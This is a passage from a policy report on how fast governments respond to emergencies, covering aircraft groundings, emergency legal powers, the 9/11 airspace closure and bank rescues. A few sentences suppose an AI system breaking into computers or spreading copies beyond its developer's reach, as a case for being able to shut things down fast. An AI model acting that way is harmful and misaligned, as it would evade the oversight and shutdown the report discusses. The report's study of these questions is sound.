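The closure fixed one danger but created another, a formula shortage that worsened through the spring. By early May, one retail tracker reported that about 40 percent of formula products were out of stock nationally. The government had at least two powers it could have used in February. The FDA could have relaxed its rules on foreign formula, but did not do so until May 16. President Joe Biden could have used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to put chosen orders first in line, but did not do so until May 18. He also used military-contracted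 aircraft to bring in formula from Europe, and the first flight landed on May 22, four days after his announcement.

At a meeting in June, Biden said he had learned in early April how serious the formula shortage was. Formula makers told him they had known from the start. The health department's inspector general later found that the FDA lacked adequate procedures for handling formula complaints, inspections and recalls.

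### Why officials waited

In several of these cases, the official who could act did not have the warning, or had no clear duty to act on it. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the December crash estimate, and the investigators never established which senior leaders knew of it. Copies of the Abbott complaint mailed to senior FDA officials did not reach them, and the deputy commissioner for food policy said he first heard of it in February. After the FAA case, the inspector general asked the agency to write down how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday.

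Fear of a false alarm is harder to demonstrate, because officials rarely admit to it. After Katrina, the House Select Committee described a "risk-averse culture" in government, but it inferred this from officials' behavior. Shepardson reports that FAA officials did complain in March 2019 that other countries were grounding the MAX before they had data linking the crashes, which suggests that the officials thought acting early was a mistake in itself. China's regulator required less evidence. It grounded the MAX because both planes were new and had crashed soon after takeoff, citing "zero tolerance" for safety hazards.

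China may have had other reasons to move fast. Goh, reporting for Reuters, notes that it wanted to show its independence as a regulator and was developing its own airliner. Zhou and Lu report in *China's 'zero tolerance' attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8* that some industry insiders credited a long-standing caution about safety. But grounding the planes was expensive for China, whose airlines flew 97 of them, compared with 74 in the United States.

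Reliance on the regulated company did the clearest damage in the MAX case. Late in certification, the FAA handed final approval of the MCAS software to Boeing, and FAA engineers first reviewed it in detail only after the Lion Air crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In a flight simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, compared with the 4 seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and called the outcome "catastrophic". House investigators found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

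The final decision depended on Boeing too. On the morning of March 13, the company called Bahrami, showed him that the two flight paths were alike, and described a part from the wreckage whose position meant MCAS could have been active. Bahrami immediately told the acting head of the FAA that they needed to ground the fleet. Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension that day, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*.

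The FDA depended on others in much the same way. Formula makers had no legal duty to warn it of shortages, and in February 2020 it was waiting for the CDC to explain the faults in the CDC's own kits. An FDA official visited the CDC's laboratories on February 22 and 23, two weeks after the first reports of faulty kits, and found problems that pointed to contamination.

Waiting for formal requests delayed the other two responses. During Katrina, the National Guard Bureau avoided this delay by sending troops toward the affected states based on expected needs and sorting out specific requests later. On August 31, its chief telephoned the commander of the Louisiana Guard, who asked for 5,000 soldiers and told him where to send them. Federal agencies could have done the same under the unused annex. The FDA changed its testing policy five days after laboratories formally asked it to, but their difficulties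 had already been public for 12 days when they asked.

All four cases were chosen because the response was slow, so it is easy to mistake common features of government, such as muddled responsibilities and nervous officials, for causes of delay. Fast responses may have these features too. The comparisons with China's regulator and the National Guard are better evidence, because each faced the same event at the same time as a slower organization and moved faster.

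### Whether waiting was reasonable

Officials may have made sensible decisions with the evidence they had. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), its testimony to Congress two months after the grounding, calls the agency's response "fact-based" and "data-driven". Outside the agency, the founder of the Aviation Safety Network, which compiles accident data, also urged people on March 11 not to jump to conclusions. The inspector general found that some early data pointed to different causes for the two crashes.

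The FAA's figures partly support this defense. A 25 percent chance of an accident in 60 days is roughly 0.5 percent a day, so waiting three and a half days carried a risk of less than 2 percent. The risk fell further once other countries had grounded their planes. Waiting briefly for better data was not an outrageous risk, though a temporary grounding would also have done little harm compared with a third crash.

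The decision in December mattered more, because an earlier grounding would have prevented the second crash. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019, about seven months later. Its estimate of 15 crashes assumed a future fleet of 4,800 planes, and only 387 were in service by March. If the risk was proportional to the number of planes and the months they flew, the expected number of crashes before the repair was about

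15 × (387/4,800) × (7/360) ≈ 0.024

or a chance of roughly 2 percent. This assumes that all 4,800 planes would fly for the full 30 years, so the true implied risk was probably somewhat higher. The House committee instead spoke of one crash every two years, which is the average over the fleet's whole life and overstates the risk while the fleet was small.

The weak point in the FAA's estimate was its assumption that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If 1 in 10 failed, the chance of a crash before the repair would rise to about 21 percent. The FAA already had reason to doubt the lower figure, because one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had failed. The other crew had landed the same Lion Air plane safely the day before the crash. Boeing's simulator result would have been another reason for doubt. The decision to wait may have been reasonable given the estimate,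 but the FAA had accepted that estimate too easily.

The FDA also had reason to be cautious about tests. Of the first 125 authorization requests it received from laboratories for COVID-19 tests that detect the virus itself, 82 had problems with design or validation. In March 2020 it allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection, without prior authorization. Many were inaccurate, and the FDA tightened the rules in May. But on February 8 the FDA had options between strict review and no review. It could have let laboratories drop the faulty component of the CDC kit much sooner than February 26.

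The defense is weaker for Katrina. The House Select Committee accepted that officials were "trying their best", and failed telephones did leave them with poor information after landfall. But before landfall, forecasters tracked the storm with what the committee called startling accuracy, and a planning exercise named Hurricane Pam had already covered a catastrophic hurricane hitting New Orleans. The annex also told agencies not to wait for a full picture, on the assumption that assembling one might take 24 to 48 hours.

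In the formula case, caution about closing the plant made sense. Genetic tests did not match the bacteria in the plant to those from the two sick babies whose samples were available, and closing the plant caused a severe shortage. An inspection carried almost none of that risk, since inspectors could have visited in November and let the plant keep running if they found nothing serious.

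## How emergency action gets its legal authority

The officials who delayed grounding the 737 MAX or loosening the rules on COVID-19 tests already had the power to act. But when no existing power clearly covers the measure officials want, getting legal authority can take longer than deciding to act.

To get legal authority, officials can use a power already in law, declare an emergency to gain further powers, or ask the legislature for a new statute. Signing an order under an existing power can take minutes, and a president can declare an emergency the same day. A new statute usually takes days, even when almost every legislator supports it.

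### Powers officials can use at once

A standing authority is a power that an official can use without new legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) separates powers that are always available from standby powers, which become available only when the president declares a national emergency. The always-available powers include the FAA's power to ground planes and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run after determining that an electricity emergency exists. Kranz's *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (2026) counts eight such orders between 2020 and 2024, all of which responded to extreme weather and lasted one to four days.

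An agency's order to one company can usually take effect immediately, but a rule for a whole industry often takes a year or more. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite and consider public comments, and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect.

An agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause" to find that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must explain its reasons in the rule. With good cause, the agency can also skip the 30-day wait and put the rule into effect on the day it publishes it. Agencies often ask for comments afterward.

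Agencies often use the good cause exception. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. They cited good cause for 77 percent of those rules.

Courts sometimes reject a claim of good cause. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that let a truck engine maker pay penalties instead of meeting a pollution standard, because one company's failure to comply was not an emergency. In 2004 the same court had accepted good cause for rules that let the government take licenses from pilots it considered security threats. Slow drafting does not always defeat the claim. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted good cause for a COVID-19 vaccine rule for health workers, even though the health department had taken two months to write it.

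### Declaring a national emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a US president activates standby powers. It works in five steps:

1. The president declares a national emergency, publishes the proclamation and sends it to Congress. The act does not define an emergency or require any particular evidence.
2. The president names the statutes that officials will use, either in the declaration or in a later order.
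3. Officials use the powers in those statutes. The declaration gives them no specific powers itself, and each statute may set further conditions.
4. After a year the emergency ends, unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary.
5. The president can end the emergency sooner, and so can Congress, by a joint resolution that the president may veto.

The executive branch can take the first three steps without outside approval, so they can all happen in a day. On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and authorized the military to call up reservists.

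The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) lists 137 powers that a president's declaration may unlock and 13 more that need a declaration by Congress. The center, a legal policy institute at New York University, updated this count in 2024. The powers range from the trivial, such as waiving the weight limit for trucks carrying jet fuel on one stretch of highway in Maine, to the alarming, such as suspending rules on chemical and biological weapons, including the ban on testing them on people. By the center's count, 96 of the 136 powers in the guide's first edition needed only the president's signature.

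A president may not need a new declaration. In March 2026 the White House renewed a national emergency, first declared in April 2015, over "malicious cyber-enabled activities," according to the Congressional Record's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026). If an AI system started breaking into computers, that emergency might already cover some of the response.

Ending an emergency is much slower than starting one. Congress could originally end one without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling effectively invalidated that method. The act still has a fast track, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, the full chamber has 3 days to vote, and the other chamber then gets the same time. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, passage can take 36 days, or about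 48 if the chambers have to reconcile their versions. If the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies. Only one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. The National Emergencies Act requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency, but Congress has rarely done so.

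### Passing a new law

Legislatures can move fast in a crisis. The table shows how long five emergency laws took to enact, measured both from the introduction of the bill and from the start of the crisis.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Time from introduction | Time from start of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland's emergency banking law | October 6, 2008 | October 6, 2008 | Same day | 7 days after the government announced its first bank takeover |
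| USA PATRIOT Act | October 23, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 3 days | 45 days after the September 11 attacks |
| US authorization for the use of military force | September 14, 2001 | September 18, 2001 | 4 days | 7 days after the September 11 attacks |
| UK Coronavirus Act | March 19, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 6 days | 54 days after the announcement of the first UK cases |
| CARES Act (US economic relief) | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 days | 67 days after the first confirmed US case |

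Counting from a bill's introduction can make a legislature look faster than it was. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft of what became the Patriot Act on September 19, 37 days before the president signed it, and both chambers had passed earlier versions before the final bill appeared. For the CARES Act, the same method would make Congress look slower, because the Senate put the act's text into an unrelated tax bill from January 2019. The table therefore counts the CARES Act from March 19, 2020, when senators introduced the relief package itself.

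Short or ready-made texts help legislatures act quickly. The core of the 2001 US force authorization is a single 60-word sentence, and both chambers of Congress passed it on the day senators introduced it. The UK government based its much longer Coronavirus Act partly on a draft it had already prepared for an influenza pandemic. Disagreement slows legislation down. The US bank rescue law of 2008 took about two weeks from the Treasury's first draft, partly because the House voted down an earlier version.

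A government can also act first and get a statute later. On March 6, 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with enemies. The Congressional Research Service calls that authority "somewhat questionable". On March 9, Congress passed a law supporting the closure.

### Courts usually come later

Courts rarely stop an emergency measure before it takes effect, because people generally cannot challenge an order until it exists and threatens to harm them. To block it immediately, they usually must persuade a judge that they will probably win and that waiting would cause harm a later ruling could not repair. The Constitution also does not always require the government to hold a hearing before it acts. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten food without a hearing, since the owner could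 sue afterward.

The best-known American example is the steel seizure of 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on April 8 President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take control of most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute authorizing this. The next day, a judge refused to block the seizure. Another judge ruled against it on April 29, but an appeals court put that decision on hold.

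On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He returned them that day, after the government had held them for 55 days, and the workers began a strike that lasted over seven weeks. The ruling was easy to carry out because little had changed at the mills. Their managers had kept running them, and on May 3 the Court had barred the government from changing wages while the case continued.

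Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories. It instead let presidents seek a court order delaying a strike for up to 80 days, but Truman chose not to seek one.

Some courts take much longer. On May 23, 2025, the Department of Energy used section 202(c) to order the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its planned closure. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the order on September 11, 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). It held that the power covers only a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. The ruling came 476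 days after the order, which had expired more than a year earlier. By then, the department had replaced it with a series of similar orders, and the company had already spent $53 million complying with the first order alone, according to Kranz.

Courts can block an emergency measure before anyone has to comply with it, if the deadline leaves them enough time. On November 5, 2021, the Labor Department published an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested. The rule gave employers at least a month to comply, and an appeals court suspended it on November 6. Another appeals court later reinstated the rule, but the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. An order to take an AI model offline within hours would probably be carried out before any judge read it.

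### Britain's seven-day limit

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broader powers than most American statutes, but for a shorter time. The act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can include disruption of food, money, energy or communications.

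The government can make emergency regulations if an emergency is happening or about to happen, new rules are needed urgently, and relying on existing law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. These regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could do. They normally go through the monarch, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

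Ministers must then put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Parliament can also amend them. The regulations cannot, among other things, ban strikes or force people into military service.

The government did not use these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed government business in the House of Commons, argued that the pandemic did not meet the act's test because ministers had known about it early enough to pass an ordinary law. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought the government should have used the act and had probably avoided it because the act would have given Parliament more control.

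Ministers based England's lockdown mainly on a public health law from 1984. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of March 23, 2020, and the health secretary signed the regulations at 1 p.m. on March 26. The 1984 law gave Parliament 28 days to approve them, not counting long breaks. The House of Commons did not debate them until May 4, 39 days after they took effect.

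### Whether broad powers are worth the risk

The main argument for broad standing powers is speed. In the earlier example, harm doubles every 6 hours, so it would grow about 4,000-fold during a 3-day wait for a statute. A crisis can also keep legislators from meeting. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax closed congressional offices while the Patriot Act was still pending. A legislature also cannot list every danger in advance. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin described emergencies as conditions too unstable or infrequent to deal with "according to rule", which is a good reason to write emergency powers in general terms.

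The case against emergency powers rests on how presidents have used them. Truman declared an emergency during the Korean War, and the government was still using it in the Vietnam War. In 1972 the Senate set up a committee to study ending it. The committee found that three other emergencies were in force, including one Roosevelt had declared in 1933, and counted 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers.

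Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to fix this, but yearly renewal soon became routine. In November 2021, 37 emergencies were in effect, the oldest from 1979. Trump renewed the September 2001 emergency again in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because most declared emergencies support economic sanctions, which may have good reasons to last for years.

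Using an emergency as a pretext is more worrying. In February 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions. President Joe Biden ended it in 2021. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* accuses presidents of both parties of abusing emergency powers, and criticizes Biden for using the COVID-19 emergency to try to cancel student debt.

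Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, citing high prices and inadequate supply. The declaration led the Interior Department to cut environmental reviews for energy projects from as much as a year to about 14 days, and more detailed reviews from two years to about 28 days. The department approved one uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing it would use the faster procedure.

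Kranz doubts that there was an emergency. The declaration left out wind and solar power, and the administration halted wind projects that could have added electricity. It also rushed a coal mine expansion through review, though the expansion would take months or years to produce more energy and would then continue until 2039. Supporters of the emergency measures point to growing demand for electricity. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a group of states led by West Virginia asked the full appeals court to reconsider the Campbell ruling, saying it limited federal power "at a hard moment for the grid".

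Courts have been reluctant to settle whether an emergency is real. In 2020 a federal judge declined to rule on the border emergency because the National Emergencies Act gives courts no standard for judging whether an emergency exists. States challenged the energy emergency in May 2025, and in October 2026 a judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*.

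Speed matters most in the first hours and days, while much of the evidence of abuse concerns the months and years that follow. A power that is easy to use once but hard to extend would therefore keep most of the speed and prevent much of the abuse. Britain's seven-day limit works this way because it doesn't delay the first order. The U.S. House's *Article One Act* (2026), a bill to amend the National Emergencies Act, would require Congress to pass a joint resolution before a president could renew an emergency. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), by the law professor Somin, also calls for tighter congressional control. His proposals include short time limits, congressional approval and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

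A time limit does little if the same official can renew the order. Each section 202(c) order for the Campbell plant lasted at most about 90 days, but the Department of Energy kept issuing new ones. It issued the seventh on November 13, 2026, two months after losing in court (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping it open. Someone other than the official who issued the order needs to approve any extension.

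The pandemic exposed another weakness of the seven-day limit, which the British government could avoid by using a law with looser controls. A brief order can also do lasting damage if officials abuse it, since a company forced to shut down for a week may lose customers for good. Short limits only reduce that risk, but they still seem better than making officials wait days for a statute.

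## Halting an activity: the September 11 airspace closure and aircraft groundings

Once an order has legal force, people still have to carry it out. They can often do this fastest when the order is to stop doing something. On September 11, 2001, air traffic controllers cleared the airspace over the continental United States about two and a half hours after one manager told them to. They had never done it before and probably didn't know a plan for it existed.

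### The morning of September 11

The table gives a timeline of the order to land all aircraft. Its times come from *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, and from the FAA's chronology.

| Time | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | Hijackers attack the crew of American Airlines flight 11 | Harm begins |
| 8:19 | A flight attendant reports the hijacking to the airline by phone | Detection ends |
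| 8:25 | A controller in Boston hears a hijacker on the radio | Decision |
| 8:46 | Flight 11 hits the World Trade Center's North Tower | Decision |
| 9:03 | United Airlines flight 175 hits the South Tower | Decision |
| 9:04 to 9:08 | The FAA stops takeoffs in the Northeast, then all takeoffs toward New York | Decision |
| 9:25 | The FAA stops all civilian takeoffs nationwide | Decision |
| 9:37 | American Airlines flight 77 hits the Pentagon | Decision |
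| About 9:42 | The FAA orders all aircraft to land at the nearest airport | Decision and authorization end |
| 10:03 | United Airlines flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania | Implementation |
| 12:16 p.m. | Only military and emergency aircraft are still flying | Implementation ends |

The reaction time was just over four hours. Detection took 5 minutes, the decision took 83 and implementation took 154. Authorization added no time, because nobody had to sign a document before controllers could act. The FAA issued its formal notice closing the airports at 10:39, almost an hour after the order to land.

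More than half of the decision stage passed before the second crash. FAA procedures assumed that hijackers would want to land and negotiate, and White House staff took the first crash for an accident. The second crash ended that uncertainty, and Boston's control center stopped departures a minute later. The nationwide ban on takeoffs came 22 minutes after the second crash, and the order for planes to land came 17 minutes after that.

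About 4,500 aircraft were in the air when the order went out. Almost 75 percent of them landed within an hour (Levin, 2002, *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*). The aviation trade publication AIN (2007) put the last landing in the continental United States as late as 2:07 p.m., which would extend the reaction time to nearly six hours.

The closure did not stop any of the four known hijackings. The last hijacked plane took off at 8:42, four minutes before the first impact, so even an instant ban on takeoffs at 8:46 would have been too late. The attack was over in 109 minutes, too fast for a government that needed about 242 minutes to complete the closure. The closure could only have prevented further hijackings, and nobody has shown that there were any to prevent.

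A much smaller measure, warning pilots to secure their cockpits, might have helped. Soon after the second impact, Boston's control center asked the FAA's Command Center in Virginia to send that warning to pilots across the country. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Command Center did so. United sent the crew of United 93 its own warning about cockpit intrusions four minutes before hijackers took over the plane at about 9:28, so an FAA warning might not have saved that flight either.

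### Why the order to land worked

September 11 was Ben Sliney's first day as the Command Center's national operations manager. At 9:25, the Command Center ordered a nationwide ban on takeoffs while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing one. Sliney ordered planes to land after learning from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon.

Sliney said in sworn testimony at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) that he believed he had the authority to give both orders. He described the ban on takeoffs as "a natural extension" of the regional bans already in place. Monte Belger, the FAA's second-in-command that day, agreed that the Command Center had the authority. Its staff stopped takeoffs somewhere almost every day, though never on that scale.

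Sliney's initiative may have saved only a few minutes. Belger testified that people at the Transportation Department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. The department at first credited its secretary, Norman Mineta, with ordering planes to land at 9:25, while an FAA account had the agency's head, Jane Garvey, ordering the nationwide ban on takeoffs at 9:26, according to AIN. If those accounts are even roughly right, similar orders would soon have come from above, but the control rooms did not have to wait for them.

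Controllers could also reach almost everyone who had to obey. They were already talking to pilots by radio, and airlines could send messages to their own cockpits. Controllers explained very little. One told CNN (2002) that they simply asked pilots to make sure their cockpits were secure and say where they would land.

Every pilot and controller already knew how to handle a landing, and every plane had to land eventually, so the order changed only where and when. Controllers normally send about 20 flights an hour to new destinations because of bad weather or emergencies. That morning they rerouted more than 1,100 in 15 minutes, over 200 times the usual rate, but each diversion was a familiar task. They were also lucky that the weather was good across the country and that the order came in the morning. Levin points out that by late afternoon there could have been 7,500 aircraft in the air.

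Planning seems to have mattered less than practice. The military had grounded civilian flights for air defense exercises in 1960, 1961 and 1962, according to Air & Space's *The Day Nobody Flew*. A 1971 manual set out how to clear the sky in a defense emergency, and controllers did much of what it described on September 11. But AIN reported that FAA officials were probably unaware of the manual and had to retrieve it from the archives afterward.

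Pilots had a strong reason to comply, since any plane might have been the next target. At 9:00, 25 minutes before the government's nationwide ban, an American Airlines executive ordered the airline's flights in the Northeast that had not yet taken off to stay on the ground.

Airlines are less cooperative when an order costs them money and the danger is harder to see. In November 2025, during a government shutdown, the FAA ordered carriers to cut flights because too few controllers were at work. When it lifted the order, the agency said it knew of reports that some carriers had not complied and that it was considering enforcement, according to Fortune (2025).

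### The military response on the same morning

The military had much less success. Under the official procedure, FAA headquarters had to ask the Pentagon's command center for help. The command center then needed approval from the defense secretary's office before it could pass orders to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command.

Boston's controllers skipped most of these steps and telephoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly at 8:38. The military could also act before getting formal approval. The sector's commander asked to launch fighters, and his superior recalled telling him to go ahead and get the authority later. But the hijackers had turned off the device that identifies a plane to controllers, and nobody could tell the fighter pilots where to go. The fighters took off at 8:53, after Flight 11 had crashed.

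That call gave the military nine minutes' notice, the most it had for any of the four planes. By 9:34, FAA headquarters knew that United 93 had been hijacked, but it never asked for military help. At 9:49 the Command Center suggested that someone decide whether to send fighters, and headquarters replied that everyone had just left the room. NORAD first heard about the flight at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed.

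Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked planes sometime between 10:10 and 10:15. The message reached NORAD's northeastern sector at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. If the passengers of United 93 had not fought back, the 9/11 Commission estimated, the plane would probably have reached Washington by 10:23, at least eight minutes before the sector received the authorization.

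Other pilots did get permission to shoot. The Secret Service asked an Air National Guard unit near Washington to protect the White House, and the lead pilot of the fighters that took off from 10:42 could decide whether to fire. NORAD's headquarters did not know about these fighters. The informal route was faster, but it left two groups of armed aircraft over Washington with different instructions.

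Some delay in ordering a shoot-down is reasonable, because a mistaken one kills everyone on board. Officials should require far stronger evidence for a shoot-down than for an order to land. At about 10:30, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to attack. The aircraft was a medical helicopter. But the need for strong evidence doesn't excuse the officers who held the message back, because they did so out of confusion about it, not because they had weighed the evidence and found it weak.

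### The 737 MAX 9 in January 2024

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused door opening) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew returned safely to Portland, Oregon, and the airline grounded all 65 of its MAX 9s that night. The FAA began collecting data the same day. On January 6 it concluded that other MAX 9s might be unsafe and grounded about 171 of them, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

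The order's legal form helped speed the grounding, because the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) banned further flights from the moment an airline received it. The formal rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), took effect on January 18, when the planes had already been on the ground for 12 days.

On January 6, Alaska Airlines resumed flying 18 of the planes it had voluntarily grounded, because their recent maintenance had included a thorough check of the door plugs. It flew them until the directive arrived, according to Flightradar24's *The 737-9 MAX grounding*.

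The evidence was much simpler than in 2019, when the FAA waited for data linking two crashes. The FAA did not need flight data to see that a large hole in the side of a plane was dangerous. It may also have learned from the criticism it received for waiting in 2019.

Restarting took much longer than stopping. The FAA had expected inspections to take four to eight hours per plane, but Boeing had to revise its instructions, and the agency then wanted results from 40 trial inspections. It approved the process on January 24, 18 days after the grounding (FAA, 2024). *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) similarly reports that controllers took two days to begin reopening the airspace they had closed in a morning. Estimates of the disruption from a halt should therefore include the time needed to undo it, which may be far longer than first expected.

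### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges can halt trading without anyone having to decide on the day. Their market-wide circuit breakers trigger when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect on trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stops for 15 minutes, if the fall happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Stops for 15 minutes, if the fall happens before 3:25 p.m. |
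| 20% | Stops for the rest of the day |

Regulators approved these thresholds in 2012, so on the day of a crash the exchanges only have to measure the index and stop trading.

As COVID-19 spread in 2020, the 7 percent breaker halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. On the first three of those days, it did so within six minutes of the market opening, faster than any committee could have met. Before then, market-wide breakers had halted trading on only one day, in October 1997.

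The breakers exist to give traders time to think and find buyers, not to hold prices up. Prices kept falling despite the halts, and on March 16 the index closed down 12 percent, its worst day since 1987. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

A preset rule helps only if its threshold is set well. In the flash crash of May 2010, the circuit breakers would have halted trading only if the Dow Jones index had fallen 10 percent. It fell about 9 percent before recovering, so trading continued. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 percent and based the rule on the S&P 500 instead.

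China had the opposite problem. In January 2016 it introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. They closed the market on two of their first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Many analysts thought the rule had worsened the falls, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended it after the fourth day.

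### What these halts had in common

The airspace closure, the MAX 9 grounding and the circuit breakers all met four conditions:

- Someone on duty, or a rule set in advance, could order the halt without asking for further approval.
- The order went through channels that the people who had to obey it already used every day.
- Stopping led to a safe state that people knew how to reach.
- Those people either wanted to stop or had no practical way to carry on.

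The shoot-down order is a useful check on this list because officials gave it the same morning as the order to land. It needed approval from the top of the government, passed through several layers of command, and asked pilots to do something they had never practiced, and it failed to reach most of them. Channels could be the hardest condition to meet in other fields. Controllers could radio every plane, but nobody could count on reaching every copy of an AI system that had spread beyond its developer's computers.

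These are only a few cases, and all three successful halts are well known partly because they were fast. The 2019 MAX grounding met at least the first three conditions and still took three and a half days. The four conditions can cut authorization and implementation to hours or less, but someone still has to decide to act. A second plane hitting the World Trade Center, a hole in a fuselage and a 7 percent fall in an index each left much less room for argument than two crashes that might have had different causes.

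## Rescuing banks over a weekend

To rescue a bank, officials have to provide either money or a promise that people trust as much as money. They usually have to do it before the bank next opens. In 2008 and 2023 they did this several times within a few days, and once overnight.

Bank rescues are urgent because a bank lends out most of its deposits, often for years, while many depositors can ask for their money back at any time. If enough of them ask at once, the bank runs out of cash even if its loans and bonds are worth more than its debts. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others do. Officials can try to stop such a run by lending the bank cash, with its assets as collateral, or by guaranteeing its debts.

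### Who has to approve a rescue

US officials can use three powers without asking Congress.

| Power | What it allows | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act | The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, can lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances" | Normally five Fed governors and, since 2010, the Treasury secretary |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | The Treasury can use a fund created in the 1930s to stabilize the dollar | Treasury secretary, with the president's approval |
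| Systemic risk exception | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can protect deposits above its $250,000 insurance limit when a bank fails | Treasury secretary, after consulting the president and receiving recommendations from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's |

The third power is an exception to the rule that the FDIC must deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses of this power, five of them in 2008 and 2009.

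The next table shows how long the main rescues took, starting when officials learned that a firm or market was in immediate danger.

| Case | Alarm | First money or guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Evening of March 13, 2008 | Fed loan, March 14 | About half a day |
| AIG | September 12, 2008 | Fed loan, September 16 | 4 days |
| Money market funds | September 16, 2008 | Treasury guarantee, September 19 | 3 days |
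| Capital for US banks | September 15, 2008 | First payments, October 28 | 43 days |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | October 7, 2008 | Bank of England loan, October 7 | Same day |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 9, 2023 | Guarantee of all deposits, March 12 | 3 days |
| Credit Suisse | March 15, 2023 | Swiss central bank loans, March 16 | 1 day |

### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

On the evening of Thursday, March 13, 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns told regulators that it would run out of cash the next day. On Friday morning the Fed approved a $12.9 billion loan to it through JPMorgan Chase. According to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*, one purpose of the loan was to give Bear Stearns and officials the weekend to look for a solution.

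The law required five votes for the loan, but one governor was flying back from Helsinki. The Federal Reserve relied on a provision that lets the available governors approve a loan unanimously. Congress had added it after the September 11 attacks.

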